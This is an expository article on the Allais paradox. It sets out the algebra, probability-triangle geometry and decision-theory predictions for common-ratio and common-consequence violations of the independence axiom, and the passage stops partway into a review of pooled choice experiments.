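# Common-ratio and common-consequence violations as separate tests of the independence axiom, in people and in language models

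## One axiom and two ways to test it

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational person chooses between risky options. Most criticism of the theory has focused on one of its assumptions, the independence axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two problems in which sensible people seem inclined to violate the axiom, and experimenters have since tested people and, more recently, language models with versions of both. The common-ratio problem scales down every chance of winning, while the common-consequence problem replaces an outcome that both options share. According to expected utility theory, neither change should alter a person's preference, but a person can easily pass one test and fail the other.

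### Lotteries, utility and the axiom

In this literature, a lottery is a list of outcomes with stated probabilities that sum to one. For example, "an 80% chance of 4,000" is a lottery that pays 4,000 with probability 0.80 and nothing with probability 0.20. Writers usually leave out the chance of winning nothing, so any probability not mentioned belongs to that outcome. A sure payment is also a lottery, with a single outcome that has probability one.

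The crudest way to value a lottery is to multiply each amount of money by its probability and add the results. An 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth 3,200, which is more than a sure 3,000. Many people would still take the 3,000, and reasonably so, since the fourth thousand may matter less to them than each of the first three. Expected utility allows for this by giving each outcome a utility, a number that measures its worth to that person, and multiplying the probabilities by these utilities instead of by the amounts of money. If 4,000 has only 1.1 times the utility of 3,000 for someone, the gamble is worth 0.80 × 1.1 = 0.88 times the utility of 3,000, so that person prefers the sure 3,000.

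John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an axiomatic justification for that formula in 1947, and others soon refined it. *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018), a history of the paradox, uses a version by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage with three conditions. The person must be able to rank all lotteries without cycles, the ranking must satisfy a technical condition called continuity, and it must satisfy independence. A person chooses as if maximising expected utility if and only if their preferences meet all three conditions.

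The independence axiom is the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two a person prefers. In symbols, for any lotteries P, Q and R and any weight λ above 0 and below 1:

P is at least as good as Q if and only if λP + (1−λ)R is at least as good as λQ + (1−λ)R.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) suggests thinking of a mixture as a lottery whose prizes are tickets to other lotteries, which is also the easiest way to see the axiom's appeal. Suppose λ is one half and a coin toss decides which lottery you play. On heads you play whichever of P and Q you picked, and on tails you play R either way. Your pick matters only on heads, where the choice is between P and Q. If you prefer P to Q, it is hard to see why your pick should depend on what R is.

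### What Allais asked

Allais thought R could matter a great deal. His better-known problem, from *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (Allais, 1953), has two choices, with amounts in French francs of the time (100 million was about 285,000 dollars).

- Choose between 100 million for sure and a lottery with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
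- Choose between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million.

Allais held that a very prudent person takes the sure 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. Both options in the first choice carry an 89% chance of 100 million, which is the "common consequence" that gives the test its name. Replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing in both options produces the second choice.

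The common-ratio problem appears a couple of pages later. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) restates it as follows: a person might prefer 100 million for sure to a 98% chance of 500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by 100. Mongin remarks in a footnote that Allais's original example had a more complex structure than the textbook form, so later writers may have simplified it. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson gave both problems their algebraic form and present names in 1979.

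In the same year the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the common-ratio problem that most experimenters now copy:

- Choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000.
- Choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000.

The ratio here is a quarter. People typically take the safe 3,000 in the first choice and the riskier 4,000 in the second.

### Five options and some algebra

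McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, write both problems in one notation. It uses two prizes, a high one H and a middling one M, and two numbers between 0 and 1, p and r. The number p is the chance of winning H in option B. The number r is both the common ratio and the weight on B in B′, a blend of A and B. The examples in the last column of the table are theirs, with M = 27 dollars, H = 35 dollars, p = 0.9 and r = 0.1.

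| Option | Definition | Expected utility | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M for sure | u(M) | $27 for sure |
| B | H with probability p | p·u(H) | 90% chance of $35 |
| B′ | H with probability pr, M with probability 1−r | pr·u(H) + (1−r)·u(M) | 9% chance of $35, 90% chance of $27 |
| C | M with probability r | r·u(M) | 10% chance of $27 |
| D | H with probability pr | pr·u(H) | 9% chance of $35 |

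The third column sets the utility of receiving nothing to zero. This loses no generality, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary.

The common-ratio test compares the choice between A and B with the choice between C and D. The common-consequence test compares the choice between A and B′ with the same choice between C and D, so three choices are enough to run both tests. Kahneman and Tversky's problem has p = 0.80 and r = 0.25. Allais's common-consequence problem has p = 10/11 and r = 0.11, which multiply to give the 10% chance of 500 million.

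Now take an expected-utility maximiser who prefers A to B. This means that

u(M) > p·u(H).

Multiply both sides by r, which is positive, so the inequality keeps its direction:

r·u(M) > pr·u(H).

The left side is the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D, so the person must prefer C to D. Dividing by r reverses the argument, so a preference for C over D also implies a preference for A over B. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, u(3,000) > 0.80·u(4,000) becomes 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.20·u(4,000), so anyone who picks the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second has contradicted themselves.

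For the common-consequence test, start from someone who prefers A to B′:

u(M) > pr·u(H) + (1−r)·u(M).

Subtract (1−r)·u(M) from both sides:

r·u(M) > pr·u(H).

This is the same inequality as before, so the person must again prefer C to D. In Allais's problem, this step subtracts 0.89·u(100 million) from both sides, which leaves 0.11·u(100 million) > 0.10·u(500 million).

The algebra holds for any utility function u, however cautious the person is, and even if they value the second hundred million at almost nothing. These problems are therefore much harder for the theory to explain than an ordinary dislike of gambling, which a suitably curved utility function can account for.

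The two tests differ in how far apart the options are in expected utility. In the common-consequence test, the gap between A and B′ equals the gap between C and D. In the common-ratio test, the gap between A and B is 1/r times the gap between C and D, or four times with Kahneman and Tversky's numbers. This doesn't matter for a person who never makes mistakes, because only the sign of the gap determines their choice. But Blavatskyy and colleagues note an argument by Graham Loomes that people who sometimes make mistakes will make them more often when the options differ less in expected utility, which in a common-ratio problem means in the choice between C and D.

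The same results follow from the axiom without any utilities. C is a mixture of A and nothing, with weight r on A, and D is a mixture of B and nothing, with the same weight on B. The common-ratio test keeps the third lottery fixed at "nothing" and lowers the weight on A and B from 1 to r. The common-consequence test keeps the weight at r and changes the third lottery. In the first choice the third lottery is A, because A is a mixture of A with itself and B′ is a mixture of B with A. In the second choice it is "nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the two conditions this way, as separate special cases of independence.

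Both tests also assume that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall chances, so that a 25% chance of playing an 80% gamble is the same as a 20% chance of the prize. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries. Most people never see the two-stage version, and someone who reacted differently to the two versions could fail either test without violating independence. Mongin points out that the experiments cannot show whether independence or the compound-lottery principle has failed. The common-consequence test further assumes that 100 million for sure is the same as an 11% chance of 100 million plus an 89% chance of 100 million, and Michael Birnbaum and his collaborators have questioned whether people see those as alike. Most decision theorists still blame independence. Mongin suspects that the most influential reason is that alternative theories are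 easier to build if one keeps the compound-lottery principle.

### The probability triangle

A diagram makes the relation between the tests easier to see. Two probabilities are enough to describe a lottery over three outcomes (H, M and nothing), because the three must sum to 1. If the horizontal axis shows the chance of nothing and the vertical axis shows the chance of H, every such lottery is a point in a right-angled triangle. M for sure is at the bottom left corner, H for sure at the top, and nothing for sure at the bottom right. Moving up improves a lottery because it shifts probability from M to H, and moving left improves it because it shifts probability from nothing to M.

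An indifference line joins lotteries that a person likes equally. Under expected utility these lines are straight, and all of them have the same slope. A step to the right turns some chance of M into a chance of nothing, and costs u(M) per unit of probability. A step up turns some chance of M into a chance of H, and gains u(H) − u(M) per unit. To stay indifferent the person needs the gains to cover the costs, so the slope is

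u(M) / (u(H) − u(M)).

That expression contains no probabilities, so the slope is the same everywhere in the triangle. Cautious people have steep lines because they want a large increase in the chance of H before they accept a small increase in the chance of nothing.

Kahneman and Tversky's option A is at the corner (0, 0), B is at (0.20, 0.80), C is at (0.75, 0) and D is at (0.80, 0.20). The segment from A to B runs 0.20 across and 0.80 up, so its slope is 4. The segment from C to D runs 0.05 across and 0.20 up, so it has the same slope and a quarter of the length. Someone whose indifference lines have a slope above 4 takes A and C, and someone with flatter lines takes B and D. The person from earlier who valued 4,000 at 1.1 times 3,000 has lines with a slope of 10, and so takes A and C.

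In Allais's common-consequence problem, the segment from A to B′ runs from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.10), and the segment from C to D runs from (0.89, 0) to (0.90, 0.10). Both have slope 10 and the same length, so the second is the first shifted along the base of the triangle. In general, the segments from A to B, A to B′ and C to D all have slope p/(1−p), and the one from A to B is 1/r times as long as the other two.

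B′ lies on the line from A to B, close to A when r is small. A third comparison is therefore possible, between the choice of A or B and the choice of A or B′. If more people choose B′ over A than choose B over A, this is a mixture effect. Expected utility rules that out as well, since a blend of two lotteries can never be better than both.

Allais had in mind departures in which people are more cautious when a sure option is available. A common-ratio effect occurs when more people choose A over B than choose C over D, and a common-consequence effect occurs when more people choose A over B′ than choose C over D. Experimenters also find reverse effects, in which people take more risk when the sure option is available.

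### An argument about rational people

At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, Savage and Paul Samuelson defended expected utility theory against a small French opposition led by Allais. The two sides disagreed about whether a rational man should obey the theory. Hardly anyone there except Friedman was willing to defend it as a description of behaviour, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for explaining what real men do. Allais did not set out to show that ordinary people fail to maximise expected utility, because by Mongin's account he thought everybody already knew that. The published proceedings of the discussions don't mention his famous problem. The common view is that Allais surprised Savage with it in conversation on the fringes of the meeting, and that Savage gave the answers that violate his own theory.

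Allais argued, roughly, that a fair definition of rationality requires only that people rank options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and refuse any option that is plainly worse. Expected utility requires more, so he thought the extra requirements needed a separate justification. One way to test whether they have one is to observe the choices of people we have other grounds to call rational. If prudent, numerate people choose A and then D after thinking it over, then in Allais's view the axiom is at fault.

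Allais gave two reasons why they might. The simpler is that certainty is worth having, and only A offers it. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) described the paradox as "paradoxical in appearance only" and attributed it to a preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty. His other reason is more fundamental because it denies the intuition behind the coin toss. He argued that the chances in a lottery can complement one another. In his view, an 11% chance of winning 100 million means something different when the other 89% also brings 100 million than when it brings nothing.

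Defenders of the axiom reply that people who choose this way can be made to lose money. *The Allais Paradox* (2008), an essay for a general audience by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a compact version of this argument. Its first choice is between $24,000 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and its second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. The player prefers the sure money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, and will pay a penny to act on each preference. At noon a hundred-sided die is rolled, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. A switch then determines whether the player gets the $24,000 or the 33/34 gamble. The switch is initially set to the $24,000. Before noon the player faces the second choice, and pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the game continues after the roll, the player faces the first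 choice, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

The trick works only on a player who doesn't look ahead. One commenter on the essay objected that someone who knows they will switch back after noon has no reason to pay for the first switch. Economists have debated this more formally. Mark Machina rejected some of the principles of planning over time that the argument relies on, and Mongin reports that the debate remains open. When Samuelson offered an early form of the argument in Paris, Allais dismissed it.

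Allais also began the turn to experiment. Later in 1952 he sent a questionnaire to about a hundred people with good training in probability, chosen, he explained, so that one could consider them rational. The questionnaire was mostly an attempt to measure utility, the sampling was loose, and he did not analyse the results thoroughly until the 1970s. Proper experiments began in the 1960s. Mongin dates the modern reading of the problems to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, which treated them purely as evidence about behaviour and set aside what a rational person would choose. Nearly everyone has used them that way since.

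### One name for both tests

"Allais paradox" usually means the common-consequence problem. MacCrimmon and Larsson described this as the general usage in 1979, and Blavatskyy and colleagues follow it, though they note that some papers use the name for the common-ratio problem. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) uses it that way and tests only the common-ratio problem.

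Yudkowsky's problem is also a common-ratio problem, with r = 0.34, because the chances in the second choice are those in the first multiplied by 0.34 (0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33). He adapted it from a common-consequence problem in a paper by Kahneman and Tversky, which he cites. In their version, the first choice was between 2,400 for sure and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Yudkowsky kept the 34% and 33% in the second choice but replaced the three-outcome lottery (B′) with a plain 33/34 chance of the larger prize (B). He mentions a slight modification "for ease of math". The change does make the arithmetic easier, but it also turns a common-consequence test into a common-ratio test.

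Other labels are also used inconsistently. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), a paper on using algorithms to find violations of expected utility, treats the "certainty effect" and the "Bergen Paradox" as special cases of the common-ratio effect, whereas Kahneman and Tversky also used "certainty effect" to explain the common-consequence problem. The risky option in the choice that includes the sure payment reliably shows which test an experimenter ran. In a common-consequence test, that option can also pay the sure amount, while in a common-ratio test it pays only the high prize or nothing.

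## How theory divides the axiom between the two tests

In a connected problem, the common-ratio and common-consequence tests use the same prizes and the same p and r. Both tests include the choice between C and D, so they can differ only through B and B′. The two can look separate because experimenters most often copy Kahneman and Tversky's numbers for the common-ratio test and Allais's for the common-consequence test. Chew Soo Hong and MacCrimmon noted the connection in a 1979 working paper, and Chew and Waller built an experiment on it in 1986. McGranaghan and colleagues found only two earlier experiments, including Chew and Waller's, that set out to study it.

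### Three indifference amounts

Hold M, p and r fixed and slowly raise the high prize H. While H is low, the person prefers the safer option, and at some amount they switch to the riskier one. A connected problem has three such amounts:

- h(AB) is the value of H that makes the person indifferent between A and B.
- h(AB′) is the value of H that makes the person indifferent between A and B′.
- h(CD) is the value of H that makes the person indifferent between C and D.

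A larger amount means more caution, because the person demands a bigger prize before taking the risk. Under expected utility the three amounts are equal, since all three choices depend on whether u(M) is larger than p·u(H). With p = 0.80, for example, the person switches in all three choices when H has 1.25 times the utility of M.

McGranaghan and colleagues define three measures from these amounts:

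common-ratio measure = h(AB) − h(CD)

common-consequence measure = h(AB′) − h(CD)

mixture measure = h(AB) − h(AB′)

A positive value is the preference behind the effect of the same name, and a negative value is the reverse preference. If you add the common-consequence measure to the mixture measure, h(AB′) cancels, so

common-ratio measure = common-consequence measure + mixture measure.

The equation follows by arithmetic, assuming only that people prefer more money to less, which guarantees a single switching point. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that asking people to state such amounts is a biased way to test expected utility, but the equation holds for the underlying preferences however one tries to measure them.

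McGranaghan and colleagues give the example of someone with h(AB) = $36, h(AB′) = $34 and h(CD) = $30. The common-ratio measure is $6, the common-consequence measure is $4, and the mixture measure is the $2 difference. If the same person became more willing to gamble on long shots and h(CD) fell to $27, both Allais measures would rise by $3, to $9 and $7, and the gap would still be $2. The way someone handles small chances affects both measures equally. A gap between the two tests therefore comes from how the person treats B′, a blend of B with a sure outcome, compared with B itself, and cannot come from how they treat C and D.

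The same holds for single choices. Both tests use the person's answer to C-or-D, so someone who fails exactly one of them must have answered A-or-B and A-or-B′ differently. With the amounts above and a high prize of $35, the imaginary person chooses A over B, B′ over A, and D over C, which is a common-ratio violation but not a common-consequence violation. If the experimenter had picked $32 instead, the person, with the same preferences, would have chosen A over both B and B′ and failed both tests.

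The equation also holds for groups, with shares of people in place of amounts of money. The share choosing A over B minus the share choosing C over D equals the common-consequence difference plus the mixture difference. However, shares are a less direct guide to preferences, because random error can create gaps between shares that have nothing to do with preferences.

The cancellation works only in a connected problem. Kahneman and Tversky's problem and Allais's have different prizes and different chances in C and D, so if more people fail one than the other, the reason could lie in either pair of choices. Despite its name, the mixture measure covers only blends of a sure amount with a lottery that pays one prize or nothing. Someone could like those blends and dislike blends of two risky lotteries.

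### Betweenness

Betweenness is the rule that a blend of two lotteries is never better than both of them and never worse than both. Someone who likes two lotteries equally must therefore like every blend of them just as much. The rule is the special case of independence in which the third lottery is one of the original two. It is weaker than independence because it does not constrain how a person ranks the two lotteries once each is mixed with something else, such as a chance of winning nothing.

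In the probability triangle, the blends of two lotteries are the points on the line segment between them. If a person likes the two ends equally, betweenness puts the whole segment on one indifference line. The indifference lines are therefore straight, as under expected utility, but they need not be parallel. They can "fan out", with steep lines, which represent more caution, near the sure payment and flatter lines towards the bottom right corner, where C and D are. A person whose lines fan out this way can choose A over B and D over C.

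A person whose preferences satisfy betweenness cannot fail one test and pass the other. Suppose H equals h(AB), so that the person is indifferent between A and B. B′ is a blend of A and B, so by betweenness the person is also indifferent between A and B′. h(AB′) is defined as the amount that produces this indifference, so h(AB′) = h(AB) and the mixture measure is zero. The common-ratio and common-consequence measures must therefore agree in both size and sign.

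Chew and MacCrimmon's theory, weighted utility, satisfies betweenness. It gives each outcome a weight as well as a utility, and values a lottery at the weighted average of its utilities. The value of a blend of two lotteries is therefore an average of their two values, so it lies between them. Chew and Waller tested this theory with sets of four choices, made up of a connected problem and a pair that mixes A and B with the high prize. In one set, with prizes of $100 and $40, p = 0.5 and r = 0.1, 53% of 56 people answered in a pattern consistent with weighted utility and lines that fan out, including the 23% whose answers also fitted expected utility. Random answers would have been consistent with weighted utility and fanning out 25% of the time.

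More direct tests have given betweenness less support. Reviews by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho in 1994 and by Pavlo Blavatskyy in 2006 both concluded that people often violate the rule. The direction of the violations varied, with people liking blends in some experiments and avoiding them in others.

### What each test requires of a weighting curve

The most popular alternative to expected utility keeps the multiplication but changes the probabilities. In cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a curve w turns each probability into a decision weight, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, and a function v gives the value of each gain. The best outcome gets the weight w(its probability). The next best gets the weight for the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight already given to the better outcome. The options are then worth:

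- A: v(M)
- B: w(p)·v(H)
- B′: w(pr)·v(H) + [w(1−r+pr) − w(pr)]·v(M)
- C: w(r)·v(M)
- D: w(pr)·v(H)

In each choice, set the two values equal and solve for the v(H) that the person requires, as a multiple of v(M):

- For B against A: 1 / w(p)
- For B′ against A: [1 − w(1−r+pr) + w(pr)] / w(pr)
- For D against C: w(r) / w(pr)

A common-ratio effect requires more caution in A-or-B than in C-or-D, so 1/w(p) must be larger than w(r)/w(pr). Rearranged, the condition is

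w(pr) / w(r) > w(p).

For a common-consequence effect, compare the multiple for B′ with the multiple for D. They have the same denominator, so only the numerators matter:

1 − w(1−r+pr) > w(r) − w(pr).

Neither condition contains the function v. In this theory, attitudes to money can change the size of an effect in dollars, but its direction depends only on the curve.

The two conditions concern different features of that curve. The chance of winning in D is always p times the chance in C, and the common-ratio condition concerns whether the weights of those two chances are proportionally closer together than the weights of p and certainty. Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* gives an extreme example. A person might prefer a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, and yet prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. Halving the chance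 of winning feels much worse when it starts at certainty than when it starts at two in a million.

The common-consequence condition compares how much the weighting curve rises over two intervals of equal width, r(1−p). The left side is the rise over the last interval before certainty, which is the weight a person gives up by switching from A to B′. The right side is the rise from pr to r, which is the weight they give up by switching from C to D. An effect in the standard direction requires the curve to rise more over the last interval than over the lower one.

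Tversky and Kahneman proposed the formula

w(q) = q^γ / [q^γ + (1−q)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 gives back the stated probabilities. They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. The resulting curve has the shape of an inverted S. It rises steeply near zero, flattens in the middle and rises steeply again near one, so small chances get too much weight and large chances too little.

With Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio values, w(0.20) is 0.261 and w(0.25) is 0.291, so the ratio on the left side of the condition is about 0.90. The right side, w(0.80), is about 0.61, so the condition holds easily. With Allais's common-consequence values, the stretch of probability is one percentage point. Going from 99% to certainty adds 1 − 0.912 = 0.088 to the weight, about ten times as much as going from 10% to 11%, which adds 0.195 − 0.186 = 0.009.

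Those problems are separate, so we can't tell from their numbers which effect is larger in a connected problem. The next table uses the same curve to give all three required multiples of v(M) for each of three connected problems. The last column shows the multiple that someone using the stated probabilities would require in every choice.

| p and r | To take B over A | To take B′ over A | To take D over C | Stated probabilities |
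|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.25 | 1.65 | 1.79 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 10/11 and 0.11 | 1.38 | 1.47 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 0.10 and 0.50 | 5.37 | 5.20 | 3.20 | 10.00 |

The person requires more to accept B′ than to accept B at both sets of canonical values. The mixture measure is negative there, so the theory predicts that the common-consequence preference is the stronger of the two. With a 10% chance of the high prize and r = 0.50, the order reverses and the person slightly prefers the blend. Both Allais measures are positive in every row.

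McGranaghan and colleagues prove that this is true for every p and r when γ is between 0.279 and 1. (Below 0.279 the curve falls over part of its range, so a better chance could get a lower weight.) The common-ratio half of the proof is short. The condition is the same as w(pr) > w(p)·w(r), and with Tversky and Kahneman's formula both sides have the numerator (pr)^γ. Only the denominators differ. After multiplying out and cancelling, what remains is

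[p(1−r)]^γ + [r(1−p)]^γ + [(1−p)(1−r)]^γ > (1−pr)^γ.

The three terms in square brackets add up to 1−pr. If γ is below 1, splitting a number and raising each part to the power γ gives a larger total than raising the whole number to γ. For instance, the square roots of 4 and 5 add up to more than the square root of 9. The inequality therefore always holds. Prelec's alternative curve, w(q) = exp(−(−ln q)^α) with α between 0 and 1, produces a common-ratio effect everywhere for the same reason.

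The original version of prospect theory, from 1979, weights each outcome separately. Among the five options this changes only B′, which is then worth w(pr)·v(H) + w(1−r)·v(M). The common-consequence condition becomes

w(r) + w(1−r) < 1,

so the weights on a chance and on its opposite must add up to less than one. At r = 0.11 they add up to 0.195 + 0.699 = 0.894. The chance p does not appear in the condition at all. According to the 1979 theory, then, no change in p can turn a common-consequence preference into its reverse.

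### Common consequences away from certainty

Wu and Gonzalez (1998), in *Common Consequence Conditions in Decision Making under Risk*, applied the steepness condition to any shift of probability from nothing to the middle prize in both options, whether or not either option is ever certain. As the common consequence improves, people should become more cautious where the curve is convex (getting steeper), as in Allais's problem, and less cautious where it is concave (getting flatter).

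Wu and Gonzalez illustrate this with an example from their earlier experiments, in which 105 people chose between a 5% chance of $240 and a 7% chance of $200. Only 38% took the riskier $240. When a 30% chance of $200 was added to both options, 65% took the riskier one. When the added chance of $200 was 90% instead, the share fell back to 39%. The inverted S fits this rise and fall. The safer option raises the total chance of winning from 5% to 7% in the first version, from 35% to 37% in the second and from 95% to 97% in the third, and the curve is flattest in the middle, so the extra two percentage points carry the least weight in the second version. An experimenter who compared only the first and third versions would have concluded that these people satisfied the axiom.

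None of the options in that example is certain, so an attraction to certainty cannot fully explain common-consequence violations. Allais's own comparison is a special case because A is a sure payment. A person who chooses another option over A always gives up the last stretch of probability before certainty, where the inverted S is steepest.

### Loss aversion, disappointment and complexity

Several other theories leave the probabilities alone and add a reason to dislike risk. McGranaghan and colleagues derive predictions for five of them.

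Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory of loss aversion holds that people compare what they get with what they might have got, and that losses hurt more than gains please. In the version that McGranaghan and colleagues use, the comparison is with the other outcomes of the lottery the person chose. B is then worth

p·u(H) − Λ·p(1−p)·u(H),

where Λ measures loss aversion and the second term is a penalty for uncertainty. A has no penalty because it has only one outcome, so the person is more cautious when A is available, and both Allais measures are positive. But the penalty does not shrink in proportion as one dilutes B with A. Take p = 0.80, r = 0.25 and Λ = 0.5, and set H so that the person is indifferent between A and B. The blend B′ has a quarter of B's advantage over A in expected utility and about half of B's penalty. The person therefore prefers A to the blend, and the mixture measure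 is negative. That is true for every p and r when Λ is above 0 and no larger than 1.

In David Bell's 1985 theory of disappointment, people instead compare the outcome with the lottery's expected utility. They are disappointed when the outcome falls below it, and the penalty is proportional to the average shortfall. For lotteries that pay either one prize or nothing, Bell's formula is identical to the one above. The two theories give B′ different values, but in both the mixture measure is negative and the Allais measures are positive.

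Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment, from 1991, looks like a small variation on Bell's. In Gul's version an outcome disappoints if it is worse than the overall value of the lottery, with the disappointment already included. That makes the definition circular, but one can solve it, and with β as the strength of disappointment B is worth

p·u(H) / [1 + β(1−p)].

This change restores betweenness. Suppose a person is indifferent between A and B′. Then B′ is worth u(M), so getting M from it is neither a disappointment nor a pleasant surprise. Whether B′ is worth u(M) therefore depends only on the other two outcomes, H and nothing, and their chances are in the same ratio as in B, p to 1−p. The person must then also be indifferent between A and B. The mixture measure is zero, and the two Allais measures are equal and positive whenever β is positive.

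Cautious expected utility, which Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2015, describes a person who is unsure of their utility function. For each function they consider, they work out the sure amount worth the same as the lottery, and they value the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. Suppose B is exactly as good as M. Then B's expected utility is at least as high as M's under every function, and equal under the most pessimistic one. This still holds when A and B are mixed, so B′ is exactly as good as A and the mixture measure is zero. Mixing each of A and B with a chance of nothing gives C and D, and D's expected utility is still at least as high as C's under every function. A common-ratio preference is therefore possible, but a reverse one is not. Since the mixture measure is zero, the common-consequence measure must be the same size as the common-ratio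 measure.

Indira Puri's 2025 theory of simplicity preferences is the easiest to work with. It subtracts a penalty from a lottery's expected utility for each additional outcome. C and D have two outcomes each, so their penalties cancel and the person chooses between them as expected utility predicts. A has one outcome, B has two and B′ has three, so the penalty makes B less attractive relative to A, and B′ even less so. Both Allais measures are therefore positive and the mixture measure is negative. The two tests can differ greatly because B′ has a larger penalty than B, and a given penalty has much more effect when the gap in expected utility between A and B′ is only r times the gap between A and B. If every additional outcome adds the same penalty and r = 0.25, a person needs eight times as much extra utility from H to accept B′ as to accept B.

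The next table collects the predicted signs for each theory's usual parameter values, assuming that the person departs from expected utility at all.

| Theory | Common-ratio measure | Common-consequence measure | Mixture measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Original prospect theory | Positive | Positive | Either, depending on p and r |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Positive | Positive | Either, depending on p and r |
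| Loss aversion (Kőszegi and Rabin) | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Disappointment (Bell) | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Disappointment (Gul) | Positive | Positive, same size | Zero |
| Cautious expected utility | Positive | Positive, same size | Zero |
| Simplicity preferences | Positive | Positive | Negative |

Every theory except expected utility predicts both effects. This gives the theories only limited support, because theorists have long treated the two effects as facts that any new theory must accommodate. The theories disagree in the mixture column, which an experimenter who runs only one of the tests never observes.

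### One effect without the other

With the usual parameters, none of these theories allows a person to have one preference without the other. Unusual parameters relax this restriction slightly. If Λ is negative in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, so that gains weigh more than losses, both Allais measures turn negative and the mixture measure turns positive. The same happens in Bell's theory when a person enjoys elation more than they mind disappointment. In Gul's theory, unusual parameters reverse the sign of both Allais measures but leave the mixture measure at zero.

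Of the theories in the table, only prospect theory allows the two effects to go in opposite directions. If γ is above 1, original prospect theory predicts a common-consequence preference with a reverse common-ratio preference, and cumulative prospect theory allows that combination for some values of p and r. None of the theories predicts a common-ratio preference with a reverse common-consequence preference, whatever the parameter values. McGranaghan and colleagues found this second combination in average valuations across much of the range of p and r they tested and proposed a new theory, "upside potential", to explain it.

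In prospect theory, though, that impossibility depends on Tversky and Kahneman's particular formula for the weighting curve. The theory allows other curves, and a few simple ones show how much the results of the two tests can differ.

If w(q) = q², then w(pr)/w(r) = p² = w(p), so the common-ratio measure is zero for every p and r. But the curve keeps getting steeper, so the last stretch before certainty always weighs more than an equal stretch lower down. With Allais's numbers, the two weights are 0.0199 and 0.0021. Someone with this curve therefore passes every common-ratio test but has a common-consequence preference. If w(q) = √q instead, they still pass every common-ratio test, but their common-consequence preference reverses.

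The curve w(q) = 0.2 + 0.8q, for every q above zero, produces a common-ratio preference alone. It jumps to 0.2 as soon as there is any chance of winning and then rises in a straight line. Because the line is equally steep everywhere, the common-consequence measure is zero. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, w(0.20)/w(0.25) is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90, which is more than w(0.80) = 0.84, so the common-ratio measure is positive.

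Bending that line slightly produces the combination that no theory in the table allows. Let w(q) = 0.2 + 0.8·q^0.9 for every q above zero, with p = 0.3 and r = 0.1. The common-ratio condition holds, at 0.78 against 0.47. The common-consequence condition fails, because the last stretch before certainty has a weight of 0.051 and the lower stretch has a weight of 0.067. Probability weighting can therefore accommodate a common-ratio preference with a reverse common-consequence preference, but only with an unusual curve. This one jumps at zero and then gets flatter all the way to certainty, whereas the experiments that Wu and Gonzalez cite suggest a curve that gets steeper above a probability of roughly 0.35.

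## What pooled choice experiments show

The claim that more people violate independence in the common-ratio problem than in the common-consequence problem goes back at least to 1979, when MacCrimmon and Larsson reviewed the evidence on both. For this reason, they called the common-ratio effect "more of a 'paradox' (if either is)". Blavatskyy and colleagues quote their comment at the start of their common-ratio study, which checks the claim against four decades of later data.

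MacCrimmon and Larsson's own data show why the comparison is difficult. Of 18 people, 14 preferred a hypothetical sure $1 million to an 80% chance of $5 million. When r was 0.75, 7 of the 18 took the sure million and then the riskier option in the scaled-down choice. That number rose to 9 at r = 0.50, 11 at r = 0.25 and 12 at r = 0.10. Nobody made the reverse violation. When the prizes were thousands of dollars instead of millions and r was 0.50, only 4 of 16 people violated the axiom. Because the rate depends heavily on the numbers in the problem, a higher rate in one test could just mean that experimenters chose numbers more likely to produce violations.

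### Two pools of experiments

The same three economists reanalysed both literatures using the choices people made, whereas a conventional meta-analysis would average published statistics.

For the common-consequence test, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, searched a database in October 2017 and found 165 articles. Most were theoretical, and only 22 had new data on the classic problem with a sure option. The references in those 22 led to 11 more. They left out three of the 33 because the original researchers did not reply or could no longer find their data.

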